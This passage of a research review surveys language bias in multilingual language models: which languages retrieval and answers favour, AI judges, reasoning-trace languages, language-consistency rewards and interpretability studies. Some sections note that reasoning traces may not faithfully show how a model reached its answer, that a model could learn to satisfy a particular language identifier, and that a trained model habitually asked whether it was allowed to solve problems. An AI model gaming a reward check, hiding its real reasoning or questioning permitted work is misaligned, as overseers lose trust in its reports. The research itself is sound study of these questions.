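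Sharma and colleagues also looked at cases with no document in the language of the question. The models then drew most often on English (49.3%), followed by German (44.5%), Chinese (42.1%), Hindi (40.8%) and Arabic (39.8%). This order is consistent with a preference for high-resource languages, although the last three figures are close together.

The search stage did not follow that order. Several embedding models, including Voyage-2 and OpenAI's older ada-002, ranked Arabic documents highest for questions in German, Chinese and Hindi. OpenAI's next generation of embedding models ranked English highest. Since the preference changed between versions from the same company, it probably depends on details of training and not only on how much text each language has.

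English documents may have an advantage even when documents in other languages are more relevant. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) gave models one relevant and one irrelevant document and checked which they cited. Compared with an all-English test, the models cited the relevant document more accurately when only the irrelevant one was in another language. They were generally less accurate when only the relevant document was in another language.

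Outsiders can rarely tell whether a language effect in a commercial product comes from the search or from how the model answers. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) reports that the language of a question affected which commercial recommendations a search chatbot gave. The interface returned no citations, so the researchers could not rule out that the recommendations differed only because the search had found different pages.

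### Contradictory news reports

Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested newer models on longer and more realistic material. They filled the prompt with up to 25,000 words of news in a mixture of two languages and hid two contradictory sentences in it. For example, the original singer of Cinderfax, an invented band, might be John Delcroft in an English article and John Ashwren in a Chinese one. They asked who the singer was, then swapped the languages of the two articles and asked again.

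The Chinese version named Ashwren the first time and Delcroft the second, so a model that gave those answers in that order had followed the Chinese version both times. If it gave the same name twice, its answer depended on something other than language. The April 2026 study tested 12 models on every pairing of English, German, Chinese, Turkish and Russian, with questions in all five languages.

The models almost never pointed out the contradiction. With only 1,000 words of news, GPT-5.2 gave a single name in all 2,400 trials. The prompt asked for only a full name, which discouraged comment. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 mentioned both names in 1,113 of 3,000 trials, or 37%.

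The next table shows how many times each language won for seven of the models at the full length of 25,000 words. A language won when the model chose the version in that language both before and after the swap. The maximum for each language is 480.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Turkish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 273 | 148 | 81 | 80 | 67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 221 | 158 | 105 | 113 | 38 |
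| GPT-5 nano | 54 | 67 | 167 | 154 | 36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83 | 52 | 142 | 83 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 94 | 156 | 112 | 51 |
| Command R7B | 102 | 69 | 80 | 91 | 95 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73 | 106 | 109 | 97 | 4 |

Östling and Kurfalı appear to make an arithmetic error when they write that factors other than language decided at least 90% of cases. They compare the highest count for any language pair, 97 for English and Russian in GPT-5 mini, with a maximum of 1,200, which is the number of comparisons for all ten pairs combined. Each pair had 120 comparisons, so GPT-5 mini's answers followed language in 81% of those between English and Russian. Across all pairs, answers followed language in 54% of comparisons for GPT-5.2 and about a third for the average model.

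Those percentages still overstate the influence of language, because a model that picked names at random would appear to follow language half the time. But the actual choices did not favour each language equally, as random ones would. GPT-5 mini favoured English in 93 of its 97 cases and Russian in 4.

### Why the bias against Russian is hard to explain

Across the 12 models, Russian lost to every other language at every text length. At 25,000 words, the models favoured Chinese over Russian 567 times and Russian over Chinese 98 times. They favoured Turkish over Russian 449 times and Russian over Turkish 94 times. Östling and Kurfalı also found a general preference for Chinese, but only in the longest texts. At 1,000 words, the models favoured Chinese and English about equally.

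A ranking by training data would put Russian near the top, since it has far more text on the web than Turkish. The models could also read Russian, as they had no special difficulty finding a name when all the news was in that language. An unfamiliar alphabet is not a sufficient explanation either, because most models favoured Chinese, which does not use Latin letters.

The language of the question explains more. When asked in Russian, Llama 3.1 8B chose the Russian version in 96% of the comparisons in which its answers followed language. When asked in any other language, it did so in at most 2%. Eight of the 12 models mostly chose the Russian version when asked in Russian. So the models used Russian sources, but seldom for questions in another language. They chose Chinese sources much more often for questions in other languages.

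Spelling might contribute. The study's Chinese example keeps the invented name "Cinderfax" in Latin letters. If the Russian articles wrote the invented names in Cyrillic, they would be harder for a model to match with a question in another alphabet. Using one spelling of each name in all the languages would test this guess.

GPT-5.2, the strongest of the 12 models, did not share the average preference for Chinese. In its results, English beat Chinese 72 times and lost 5 times, and English won 87% to 97% of its decided comparisons regardless of the question's language. English ranked first and German second, which fits a preference for high-resource languages much better than the average ranking does. Most of the models that favoured Chinese were small. The three models from Chinese companies had biases similar to those of the other models, but somewhat stronger.

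The researchers ran GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, with the least possible reasoning, so a current model that reasons at length might notice more of the contradictions. The material may also have favoured English, because the articles in other languages were all translated from English and all the invented people had English names.

### AI judges

Developers often use one model to compare answers from others, either to rank them or to supply preferences for post-training. Such a judge may favour an answer because of the language it is written in. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, January 2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, on 11,478 exam questions in 15 languages. Each judge had to pick the better of two answers, one right and one wrong, with instructions to disregard their language.

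In the main test, one answer was in English and the other in a different language. The researchers measured preference as

accuracy when the English answer is right − accuracy when the other answer is right.

Suppose a judge is correct 90% of the time when the right answer is in English and 70% when it is in Swahili. The 20-point difference means it picks English answers too often. A judge that was bad at the questions but had no language preference would have a difference of zero.

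When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favoured the English answer, while M-Prometheus 14B, a model built for multilingual judging, almost always favoured the answer in the question's language. Other judges' preferences varied by language. Some of the apparent preference for English may therefore be a preference for answers in the same language as the question.

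Zhou and colleagues also had the judges compare two answers in the same language. Accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian ones and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba. It was higher in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, although Chinese and Japanese have more text on the web. Similarity to English may therefore matter as well as the amount of data.

A simpler explanation may be that judges favour text they find predictable. Perplexity, the usual measure of this, is high when a model gives a text a low probability. Judges did tend to choose the answer with lower perplexity, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4. In the detailed results for M-Prometheus, language still made a difference across pairs of answers with the same perplexity gap, most of all for low-resource languages such as Yoruba. The researchers had to rewrite answers to measure perplexity fairly, and noise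 from this step could make perplexity's role look smaller than it is.

In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (June 2026) found that AI judges mostly do not. Yin took 419 pairs of answers, each with an agreed winner, and had GPT-4.1 mini translate them into Chinese, with instructions to preserve any errors. Four judges then compared each pair in English and in Chinese. They also compared the English and Chinese versions of the same good answer, where the correct verdict is a tie.

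| Judge | Verdicts that changed in Chinese | Verdicts that changed when the English answers swapped places | Same answer in both languages: tie | English preferred | Chinese preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.4% | 15.0% | 95.6% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2% | 13.6% | 82.3% | 2.6% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.1% | 10.3% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.1% | 9.3% | 97.5% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

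Most verdicts on identical answers were ties, and the rest favoured Chinese more often than English. Translating a pair into Chinese changed more than one verdict in ten, but so did swapping the order of the two English answers. The judges' verdicts were generally unstable, and a change of language was one of several things that could change a close decision.

Translation itself still reduced accuracy somewhat, and all four judges were most accurate in English. Counting a tie as half correct, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese, and DeepSeek's fell from 90.5% to 87.8%. Some of this drop could come from translations that accidentally fixed or added an error, though the results changed little when Yin left out the 19 items that an automatic check had flagged.

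Differences in design could explain why the two studies seem to conflict. Zhou and colleagues made judges choose between a right and a wrong answer, so a judge that couldn't tell which was right had to choose on some other basis, which could be the language. Yin's judges could declare a tie. The studies also tested different models, and Yin's covered only Chinese and English, so it cannot rule out a preference for English over Swahili or Yoruba.

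### Agents that score one another

Some systems have several copies of a model work on a problem together and rate each other's proposals. Mukherjee and colleagues tried this on multiple-choice exam questions with seven agents, each with a role such as doctor, lawyer or economist. The agents scored one another's first answers, and the scores determined which agents joined the discussion. In one condition all the agents worked in English, and in the other each worked in a different language, from a list that included Greek, Turkish, Romanian, Hungarian, Quechua and isiZulu.

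Greek-speaking and Turkish-speaking agents gave each other scores about one standard deviation lower than they gave agents working in Western European languages. Romanian and Hungarian agents showed a weaker version of the pattern. Nearly all the others gave low scores to agents working in Quechua and isiZulu.

The researchers call these patterns anecdotal and say the models' limited fluency in some languages may partly explain them. That is the obvious explanation for Quechua and isiZulu, where the answers may have been worse, but it is less convincing for Greek and Turkish, which both have plenty of text online. Hostile writing between the two countries could have influenced the models, but a few descriptive scores cannot establish that. The researchers also acknowledge that choosing several Balkan languages may have exaggerated the effect.

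Accuracy on the exam questions was 75.0% when all the agents used English and 67.5% when they used different languages. The experiment does not separate the possible causes. Some agents may have misunderstood one another, scored good answers too low, or been worse at the questions in their assigned language.

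## The language models reason in

A model can answer in the user's language but reason in another. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking an Arabic word problem about Janet, who sells her ducks' eggs. The model answered in Arabic, but its thinking trace was in English. In the trace, it calculated that 16 eggs a day, minus 3 for breakfast and 4 for baking, leaves 9 to sell at $2 each, so Janet earns $18. An Arabic speaker who can't read English could check that number only by redoing the calculation.

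### Why traces are often in English or Chinese

The language of a reasoning trace, like that of a reply, depends on which languages training has made probable. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, notes that developers train most reasoning models to reason in English, which has by far the most training material for reasoning. Many smaller models then learn from a larger model's traces and pick up both its language and its methods.

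Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested six open models on 370 questions in 11 languages. Four were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on R1's output. Each prompt specified the language to reason in. On competition mathematics, when the question and the requested reasoning were both in German, 96% of the 32-billion-parameter distilled model's reasoning traces were in German. For Russian, the figure was almost 100%. For French, however, 97% of the traces were in English, and for Japanese, 80% were in Chinese and only 9% in Japanese.

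When the model didn't reason in the requested language, it nearly always switched to English or Chinese, the two most common languages in its training data. The amount of training data therefore predicts the fallback language quite well. It predicts much less well which languages the model will switch away from, since these included French and German, which are both in the top resource class. The model may have switched from Japanese to Chinese rather than English because Japanese and Chinese share characters.

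Outside mathematics, the reasoning language also varies with the language of the question. *HealMed* (2026) examined HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model, using 15 of its answers to medical questions in each of three languages. All 15 Chinese answers included a reasoning trace, and all the traces were mainly in Chinese. Nine Japanese answers included one, and seven of those traces were mainly in Japanese. Only seven Thai answers included one, and these traces often opened with English phrases such as "Okay, let's think". These numbers are too small for reliable rates.

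### What a user can learn from a trace

Qi and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace helps people oversee a model only if they can read it. This matters most when the answer is a bare number or letter, which doesn't show where a mistake occurred. But a trace may not accurately record how the model reached its answer, because the model may already have the answer and not use the reasoning it writes.

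Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, measured how much answers depend on that reasoning. They replaced one word in the reasoning with its opposite and checked whether the probability of the original answer changed. On questions that test knowledge, it changed for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. They attribute this to models knowing fewer facts in low-resource languages and so having to depend on what they have just written. On mathematics and logic questions, where the model has to work out the answer in any language, they found no such trend.

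If that is right, a Yoruba speaker can learn more about the answer from a readable trace than an English speaker can. But the evidence comes from four small open models, and only 35% of their Yoruba responses were usable.

Two people who ask the same question in different languages may also see different reasoning. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared reasoning traces that led to the same correct answer in 21 pairs of languages. In every pair, some steps were missing from one trace or came in a different order. Changing the language of the question made more difference than rewording it within one language.

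### Fidelity and the difficulty of the problem

In August 2026, Shafique and Marchisio published the most detailed test of how reasoning traces change as problems get harder. They used *PolyMath* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), which has 125 mathematics problems at each of four difficulty levels. The low level has school word problems, the medium level has exam questions and problems from easier competitions, the high level has problems from harder competitions, and the top level has olympiad and research problems.

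The researchers tested five reasoning models and three others in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, French, Russian, Swahili and Telugu, running each test three times. In every prompt, they told the model to think and answer in the language of the question. They used software to identify the language of the trace and the language of the answer separately, and so measured thinking fidelity and answer fidelity (both called "consistency" in the paper).

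The largest changes came between the low and medium levels. The table shows them for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Language | Thinking fidelity, low | Thinking fidelity, medium | Accuracy, low | Accuracy, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% | 1.6% | 47.5% | 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% | 11.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |

The answers changed language too, with answer fidelity in Bengali falling from 98.1% to 0.5%. Thinking fidelity in Bengali stayed close to zero at the two harder levels. Someone who tried the model on a few school problems would conclude that it worked in Bengali, but the model would then reason through and answer an exam question in another language.

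Accuracy rose in all three languages, although the problems were harder. Shafique and Marchisio attribute the rise to the model shifting toward a language it reasons in better. The Bengali rise of 3.4 points is weak evidence for this, because it amounts to about four problems out of 125 and could be chance. The Swahili rise of 31 points is much too large to be chance.

Wang and colleagues also report that words make up 97% of the text in the low-level problems but only 44% in the medium-level ones, where the rest is formulas. A model that reads Swahili badly can still follow an equation, which could account for some of the higher accuracy. Formulas might also explain why fidelity collapsed at the medium level, since a model may be less likely to continue in Bengali when the prompt contains less of it. Testing models on hard problems written entirely in words would separate the effect of difficulty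 from that of formulas.

The software probably did not often mistake formula-heavy text for another language, since it classified Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's answers to the same problems as being in the expected language.

Some declines were gradual. In Russian, the DeepSeek model's thinking fidelity fell from 97.1% at the low level to 86.7% at the top. The next table shows average thinking fidelity over all four levels for this model and OLMo 3 7B Think.

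| Language | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | OLMo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Chinese | 92.7% | 11.3% |
| Russian | 88.9% | 99.4% |
| French | 37.8% | 0.4% |
| Telugu | 31.1% | 1.1% |
| Bengali | 26.2% | 3.1% |
| Swahili | 26.0% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 20.2% | 0.5% |

Shafique and Marchisio conclude that sudden breakdowns are more common in lower-resource languages and those in non-Latin scripts. French is neither, yet the DeepSeek model also broke down in French, and OLMo did no better in French than in Swahili. OLMo reasoned in Russian almost every time but seldom in Chinese. These differences more likely come from which languages each developer included in the reasoning data than from how much web text each language has.

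Training for reasoning seems to weaken control of the answer's language as well. At the top level, answer fidelity was below 90% in six of the eight languages for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, but in only one for Phi-4-mini-instruct, its counterpart without reasoning training. The other two models without reasoning training stayed above 90% in all eight.

Compressing a model can change the language of its traces. Shafique and Marchisio tested models compressed to 4 bits per weight. One common method raised OLMo's thinking fidelity in Chinese from 11.3% to 44.2%, while accuracy fell from 54.0% to 49.3%. The same method lowered the DeepSeek model's fidelity in Russian from 88.9% to 61.4% and hardly affected its accuracy. A measurement on the original model may therefore not hold for a compressed copy.

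### Reasoning in one language and answering in another

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking behaved differently from the smaller reasoning models. Its thinking fidelity in Arabic was 0% at every level, and it often reasoned in English or Chinese for Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu problems too. But its answer fidelity was at least 90% in all eight languages, even at the top level. It was also the most accurate of the eight models, averaging 62.3%, but it was one of the two largest, so its accuracy may not be due to reasoning in one language and answering in another.

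Reasoning in another language and answering in the user's works well for someone who only wants the answer. But models don't reliably do this just because they are allowed to. When Shafique and Marchisio let two smaller models think in any language and specified only the answer's language, answer fidelity at the top level fell below 90% in six languages for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and in seven for Phi-4-mini-reasoning.

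Explicitly asking a model to reason in English helps somewhat. *MMATH* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 374 mathematics problems in ten languages. When the 32B distilled model was told to think in English and answer in the language of the problem, its answer fidelity rose from 45.1% to 74.6% and its accuracy slightly, from 67.0% to 68.8%.

Training for the same behaviour worked better. Luo and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 3,000 problems each. The copy that learned to reason in English and answer in the language of the problem reached 66.7% accuracy and 97.6% answer fidelity. The copy that learned to do both in the language of the problem reached 61.5% and 99.8%. Making the trace readable to the user therefore lowered accuracy by about five points. Some of that drop may come from the training material, because GPT-4o mini had translated the second copy's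 traces from English.

Reasoning in English has a disadvantage when the details are in another language. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (October 2026) gives the example of a German question about a river called the Südask. The model wrote "Sudask" after reasoning in English but kept the umlaut after reasoning in German. The study used German questions with German documents, where reasoning in German ought to help most, but forcing the model to reason in German did not beat its usual English reasoning.

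### The accuracy cost of forcing the user's language

The most reliable way to set a trace's language from outside the model is to write its first words. Qi and colleagues began each trace with "By request, I will start thinking in [language]", written in the requested language, and let the model continue. Most traces stayed in that language. The table shows averages over 11 languages without and with this opening. AIME is an American mathematics competition, GPQA contains difficult science questions, and MGSM contains school word problems.

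| Model | Thinking fidelity, AIME | Accuracy, AIME | Accuracy, GPQA | Accuracy, MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | 49.0% → 86.6% | 4.8% → 2.7% | 10.5% → 6.9% | 28.6% → 21.8% |
| R1 distilled, 7B | 48.5% → 90.7% | 17.4% → 8.3% | 25.5% → 19.2% | 50.5% → 48.9% |
| R1 distilled, 14B | 40.9% → 95.9% | 27.2% → 14.4% | 40.5% → 29.1% | 68.1% → 63.9% |
| R1 distilled, 32B | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% | 40.3% → 33.4% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
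| Skywork-OR1 7B | 27.6% → 84.1% | 31.2% → 17.2% | 26.6% → 23.4% | 57.3% → 51.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% | 53.6% → 39.8% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

Qi and colleagues write that the drop in accuracy shrinks as models get larger. This is roughly true for the school problems, but size alone does not remove the drop on hard questions. On AIME, the two 32B models lost about a third of their original accuracy and the smaller ones nearly half, but the larger Skywork model lost more percentage points than the smaller one. On GPQA, the larger Skywork model lost 13.8 points and the smaller one 3.2.

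Wang and colleagues also found that, on *PolyMath*, models did better when forced to think in English and usually did worse when forced to think in the language of the question.

Training may matter more than size. Luo and colleagues set the language by starting each trace with a restatement of the question. This raised the 32B distilled model's thinking fidelity from 40.1% to 97.7% but cut its accuracy from 67.0% to 57.6%. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model of the same size, rose from 57.5% to 99.9% fidelity, while its accuracy fell only from 74.7% to 72.3%. Luo and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained QwQ on reasoning in several languages.

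On questions that depend more on knowledge than on calculation, large models lose almost no accuracy when forced to reason in the user's language. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions in 15 languages on subjects from the humanities to science. They compared a plain instruction to think in the user's language, which models often ignored, with a forced opening like the one Qi and colleagues used. With the forced opening, average accuracy across the languages fell from 29% to 22% in the smallest distilled model, stayed at 64% in the 32B version, and rose from 69% to 71% in a 70B version based on Llama.

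The averages don't show how much the results differ between languages. When forced to reason in the language of the question, the 70B model's score rose from 51% to 62% in Bengali and from 65% to 75% in Hindi, but fell from 40% to 36% in Yoruba. Zhao and colleagues emphasise the losses, and Yoruba scores fell in nearly every model they tested, but their figures give little reason to expect a loss on this kind of question for large models and widely used languages.

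These comparisons all use open models from 2025 or earlier, so they cannot show how much accuracy the strongest models of autumn 2026 would lose. But QwQ lost only a little, which suggests that developers can reduce the loss with targeted training.

### How rewards for correct answers favour one language

Developers often improve reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more probable. A common method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. For each problem the model produces a group of attempts, and each attempt i gets a score based on how its reward r compares with the rest of the group:

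Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes attempts with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a Thai problem, four in Thai and four in English, and gets one right in Thai and three right in English. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct attempt scores +1 and each wrong one −1. The Thai scores add up to −2 and the English scores to +2. This invented example shows how training can push a model toward English even though the reward doesn't depend on language. If this continues until all the attempts are in English, later training will have no Thai attempts to strengthen.

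In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy in those languages rose from 58.6% to 65.9%, but fidelity, which here requires both the reasoning trace and the answer to be in the expected language, fell to 0% in all five. It also fell to 0% in Spanish, Arabic and Vietnamese, which were not in the training. Fidelity in the five training languages had averaged only 8.3% beforehand, so most of the shift away from these languages must have happened in earlier training.

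Cheonbok Park and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that GRPO amplified a model's existing language imbalance within a few hundred updates. Rewarding the model for using the right language limited this drift, but with a large drop in accuracy.

### Language consistency rewards

DeepSeek used a reward of this kind for R1 because the model's traces had mixed languages. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek defined the reward as the share of words in the trace that are in the target language, and added it to the reward for correct answers. DeepSeek reported that this slightly reduced performance, but accepted the loss so that people could read the traces. It had optimised R1 mainly for English and Chinese. When Zhang and colleagues tested the May 2025 version on *MMATH*, its fidelity averaged 49.4% in their five training languages.

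Zhang and colleagues first tried a small language bonus, with a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the right language. A correct answer in English still earns 0.9, so staying in the user's language raises the expected reward only if English would improve the chance of a correct answer by less than about 11 percentage points (0.1 / 0.9). With this bonus, the 7B model reached 90% to 100% fidelity in four of the five languages but stayed at 0% in Korean. A 1.5B model stayed at 0% in all five.

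M-Thinker trains a model with a reward that does not let accuracy make up for using the wrong language. An attempt gets −1 if any language other than the user's appears in its trace or answer. A wrong answer in the right language gets 0, and a correct one gets 1 plus a bonus of up to 1. Another DeepSeek model sets the bonus by comparing the trace's intermediate results with those in a correct English trace that the model being trained wrote for the same problem. The model therefore learns to follow the reasoning it already does well in English, but in the user's language.

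The table gives averages over the five training languages for the 7B model, with the much larger R1 for comparison.

| Model or training | Fidelity | Accuracy | Correct and in the expected language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 8.3% | 58.6% | 6.9% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.0% | 65.9% | 0.0% |
| Small language bonus | 76.0% | 56.6% | 43.1% |
| M-Thinker, one round | 99.2% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
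| M-Thinker, two rounds | 99.4% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 49.4% | 72.2% | 45.9% |

Zhang and colleagues say that M-Thinker almost overcomes the trade-off between fidelity and accuracy. After training, it was more accurate than the original model and used the expected language nearly every time. But training that rewarded only correct answers reached 65.9% accuracy in one round, almost nine points above M-Thinker after one round and four points above it after two. The language requirement therefore still reduces accuracy, although M-Thinker recovers much of the loss.

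With the comparison to English traces, a 1.5B version reached 35.6% accuracy after one round, compared with 31.7% without it. The benefit depended on a capable judge. When the judge was a much smaller model, the results were slightly worse than with no comparison. Fidelity carried over unevenly to languages not used in training. In Arabic, it was 82% for the 7B version and only 11% for the 1.5B version.

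The 99% fidelity may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same language identifier for the reward and the test, and a model could learn to satisfy that particular identifier. The identifier also seems strict or unreliable, as it accepted only 72.6% of R1's responses to English questions.

A language reward can also fail completely if the model almost never uses the language before training. Jinnai tried to train Qwen3-8B to reason in Japanese, with partial credit for a Japanese trace. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese, and only where the task required it. A version with further pretraining on Japanese text reached 100% within a few hundred steps. Jinnai concludes that the extra pretraining is necessary, but M-Thinker's 1.5B version went from 0.7% to 98.7% in Japanese without it. The reward design may explain the difference, since Jinnai's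 first-stage reward gave credit for a correct answer even after an English trace.

The Japanese-reasoning model was at best about as accurate as models that reasoned in English, and it did worse on the Japanese versions of science and mathematics tests. It did not gain on questions about Japanese culture either. On a test of cultural bias it scored 85.8%, against 97.9% for the model it started from. Its scores also fell on moral questions translated from English, so the training, which consisted mostly of mathematics and code, is a more likely cause than the use of Japanese. About 85% of its reasoning traces began with a question, in Japanese, about whether the model was allowed to solve this kind of problem. This habit emerged during training and contributes nothing to the solution.

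## Evidence from inside the model

A thinking trace contains only tokens the model has already produced. To study how the model selects them, researchers examine the numbers inside the network. Some methods only read those numbers, so they can establish correlations but not causes. Others change the numbers and check whether the output changes too, which is evidence of a cause. Both kinds of method need the model's weights, so nearly all of this research uses open models, most of them small.

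### The logit lens

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often between 30 and 80. At each position in the text it holds a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, and each layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the network compares h with a stored list of the same length for every token in the vocabulary. This list is the token's output embedding, e, and the comparison gives the token's logit:

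logit = h · e,

which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

The hidden state has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can make this comparison at an intermediate layer instead of the last one. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which token the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur". The model correctly answered 花, but in the middle layers the lens returned the English word "flower", which did not appear in the prompt.

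The 70B version of Llama 2 has 80 layers. On translation prompts like this one, the lens gave almost random tokens in layers 1 to 40 and mostly the English word in layers 41 to 70. The Chinese word dominated only in the last ten. The smaller versions behaved similarly, and so did all three when the task was to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. When the task was only to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that this is because every Chinese word in the test was a single token, whereas only 13% of the Russian words were. If so, English appears first partly because of how the vocabulary splits words.

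### English or shared concepts

Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that Llama 2's middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. The alternative is that the model translates its input into English, processes it in English, and translates the result back. The two explanations are hard to tell apart with the lens, because it expresses every hidden state as tokens. If a state represents the idea of a flower, and the nearest output embedding is the English word, the lens will return "flower" even if the model is not using English at all.

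They supported this account by measuring how closely the hidden state aligned with the output embeddings overall. The measure stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese became dominant. Most of what the middle layers held was therefore irrelevant to choosing the next word, and the lens could not detect it.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make the stronger claim that models make key decisions in a space centred on English. They studied whole sentences instead of single words. As Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed the words for water, lake and sun in English first, but not grammatical words such as "du". When the models wrote in Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared in the intermediate layers for 71% of the words that Gemma 2 27B generated, 69% for Mixtral 8x22B, 55% for Llama 3.1 70B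 and 41% for Aya 23 35B. Aya had the most multilingual training of the four, and Gemma the least.

Those percentages are correlations, but Schut and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the model's hidden states. They subtracted the hidden state for one idea from the state for another, such as "hate" from "love", and added the difference to the model's hidden state as it generated text. This technique, called steering, pushed the output toward the chosen topic. Differences computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the output was in French or Mandarin. The researchers reason that if the model represented ideas independently of language, differences computed from any language should work about equally well.

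This shows that directions derived from English affect output in other languages, but it does not quite show that the model's internal processing is in English. A model trained on far more English may represent topics more precisely when processing English, so English sentences would give a less noisy estimate of a concept shared across languages.

The best evidence for shared concepts comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 2 7B on two prompts. One asked the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

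| Layer of the copied state | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| after 16 | "book" in Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the copy changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The model evidently determined the output language before the word, and the two could vary separately. This evidence is causal, but the order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that other researchers found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

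They then averaged the hidden states for one concept over several languages and inserted the average. Llama 2 translated the concept better from this average than from a single language's hidden states. If each language had its own incompatible version of "book", the average would have been a useless mixture. Results were similar in six other models.

The average works whether or not the shared concepts lie near English, so this experiment contradicts Schut and colleagues less directly than the titles suggest. Together, the studies are consistent with a shared space that is closer to English than to other languages, which is roughly what Wendler and colleagues originally proposed.

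### Models with less English in their training

If the lean toward English comes from the training mix, a different mix should change it. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models of the same size. Llama 2 was trained on hardly any Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 trained further on text that is 90% Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

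On Japanese tasks, the lens showed English in Llama 2's middle layers, both languages in Swallow's, and mainly Japanese in LLM-jp's. LLM-jp's middle layers also favoured whichever of its two main languages was closer to the output language, which was Japanese for answers in Chinese and English for answers in French. The amount of data seems to determine which languages are available as intermediates, and similarity to the output language helps to determine which of them a model uses.

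In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying English's share of the text from 20% to 90%. They trained one more model on only the other four languages. They then used a second network to break each layer's activity into thousands of features, and measured how evenly each feature responded to the different languages.

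In every 12-layer model, features in the middle layers responded to many languages, while those in the early and late layers were more specific to one language. The model trained without English had the same structure, so a shared space does not require a dominant language. But in the models trained with English, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84% as English's share of the training text increased.

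Harrasse and colleagues also switched off the late features for one language and added those for another. This substantially raised the rank of the right token in the new language, although moving it to first place usually took further changes. The late features therefore help determine which language the model uses. The models they tested have at most 178 million parameters, far fewer than any commercial chatbot.

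A model with no internal bias toward English can still reply in the wrong language. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) found English prominent in the early and middle layers of Qwen3 32B but found no such bias in BLOOM 7.1B, an older multilingual model. On exam questions written entirely in the expected language, language fidelity (the share of replies identified as being in that language) averaged 45% for Qwen3 and 68% for BLOOM. BLOOM answered only 16% of the questions correctly, so some of its replies may have been too garbled for the language identifier to classify.

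### The translation barrier

A model that works out an answer in concepts shared across languages still has to put it into the user's language. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that much generation in low-resource languages fails at this last step, when the model has often found the answer but cannot express it.

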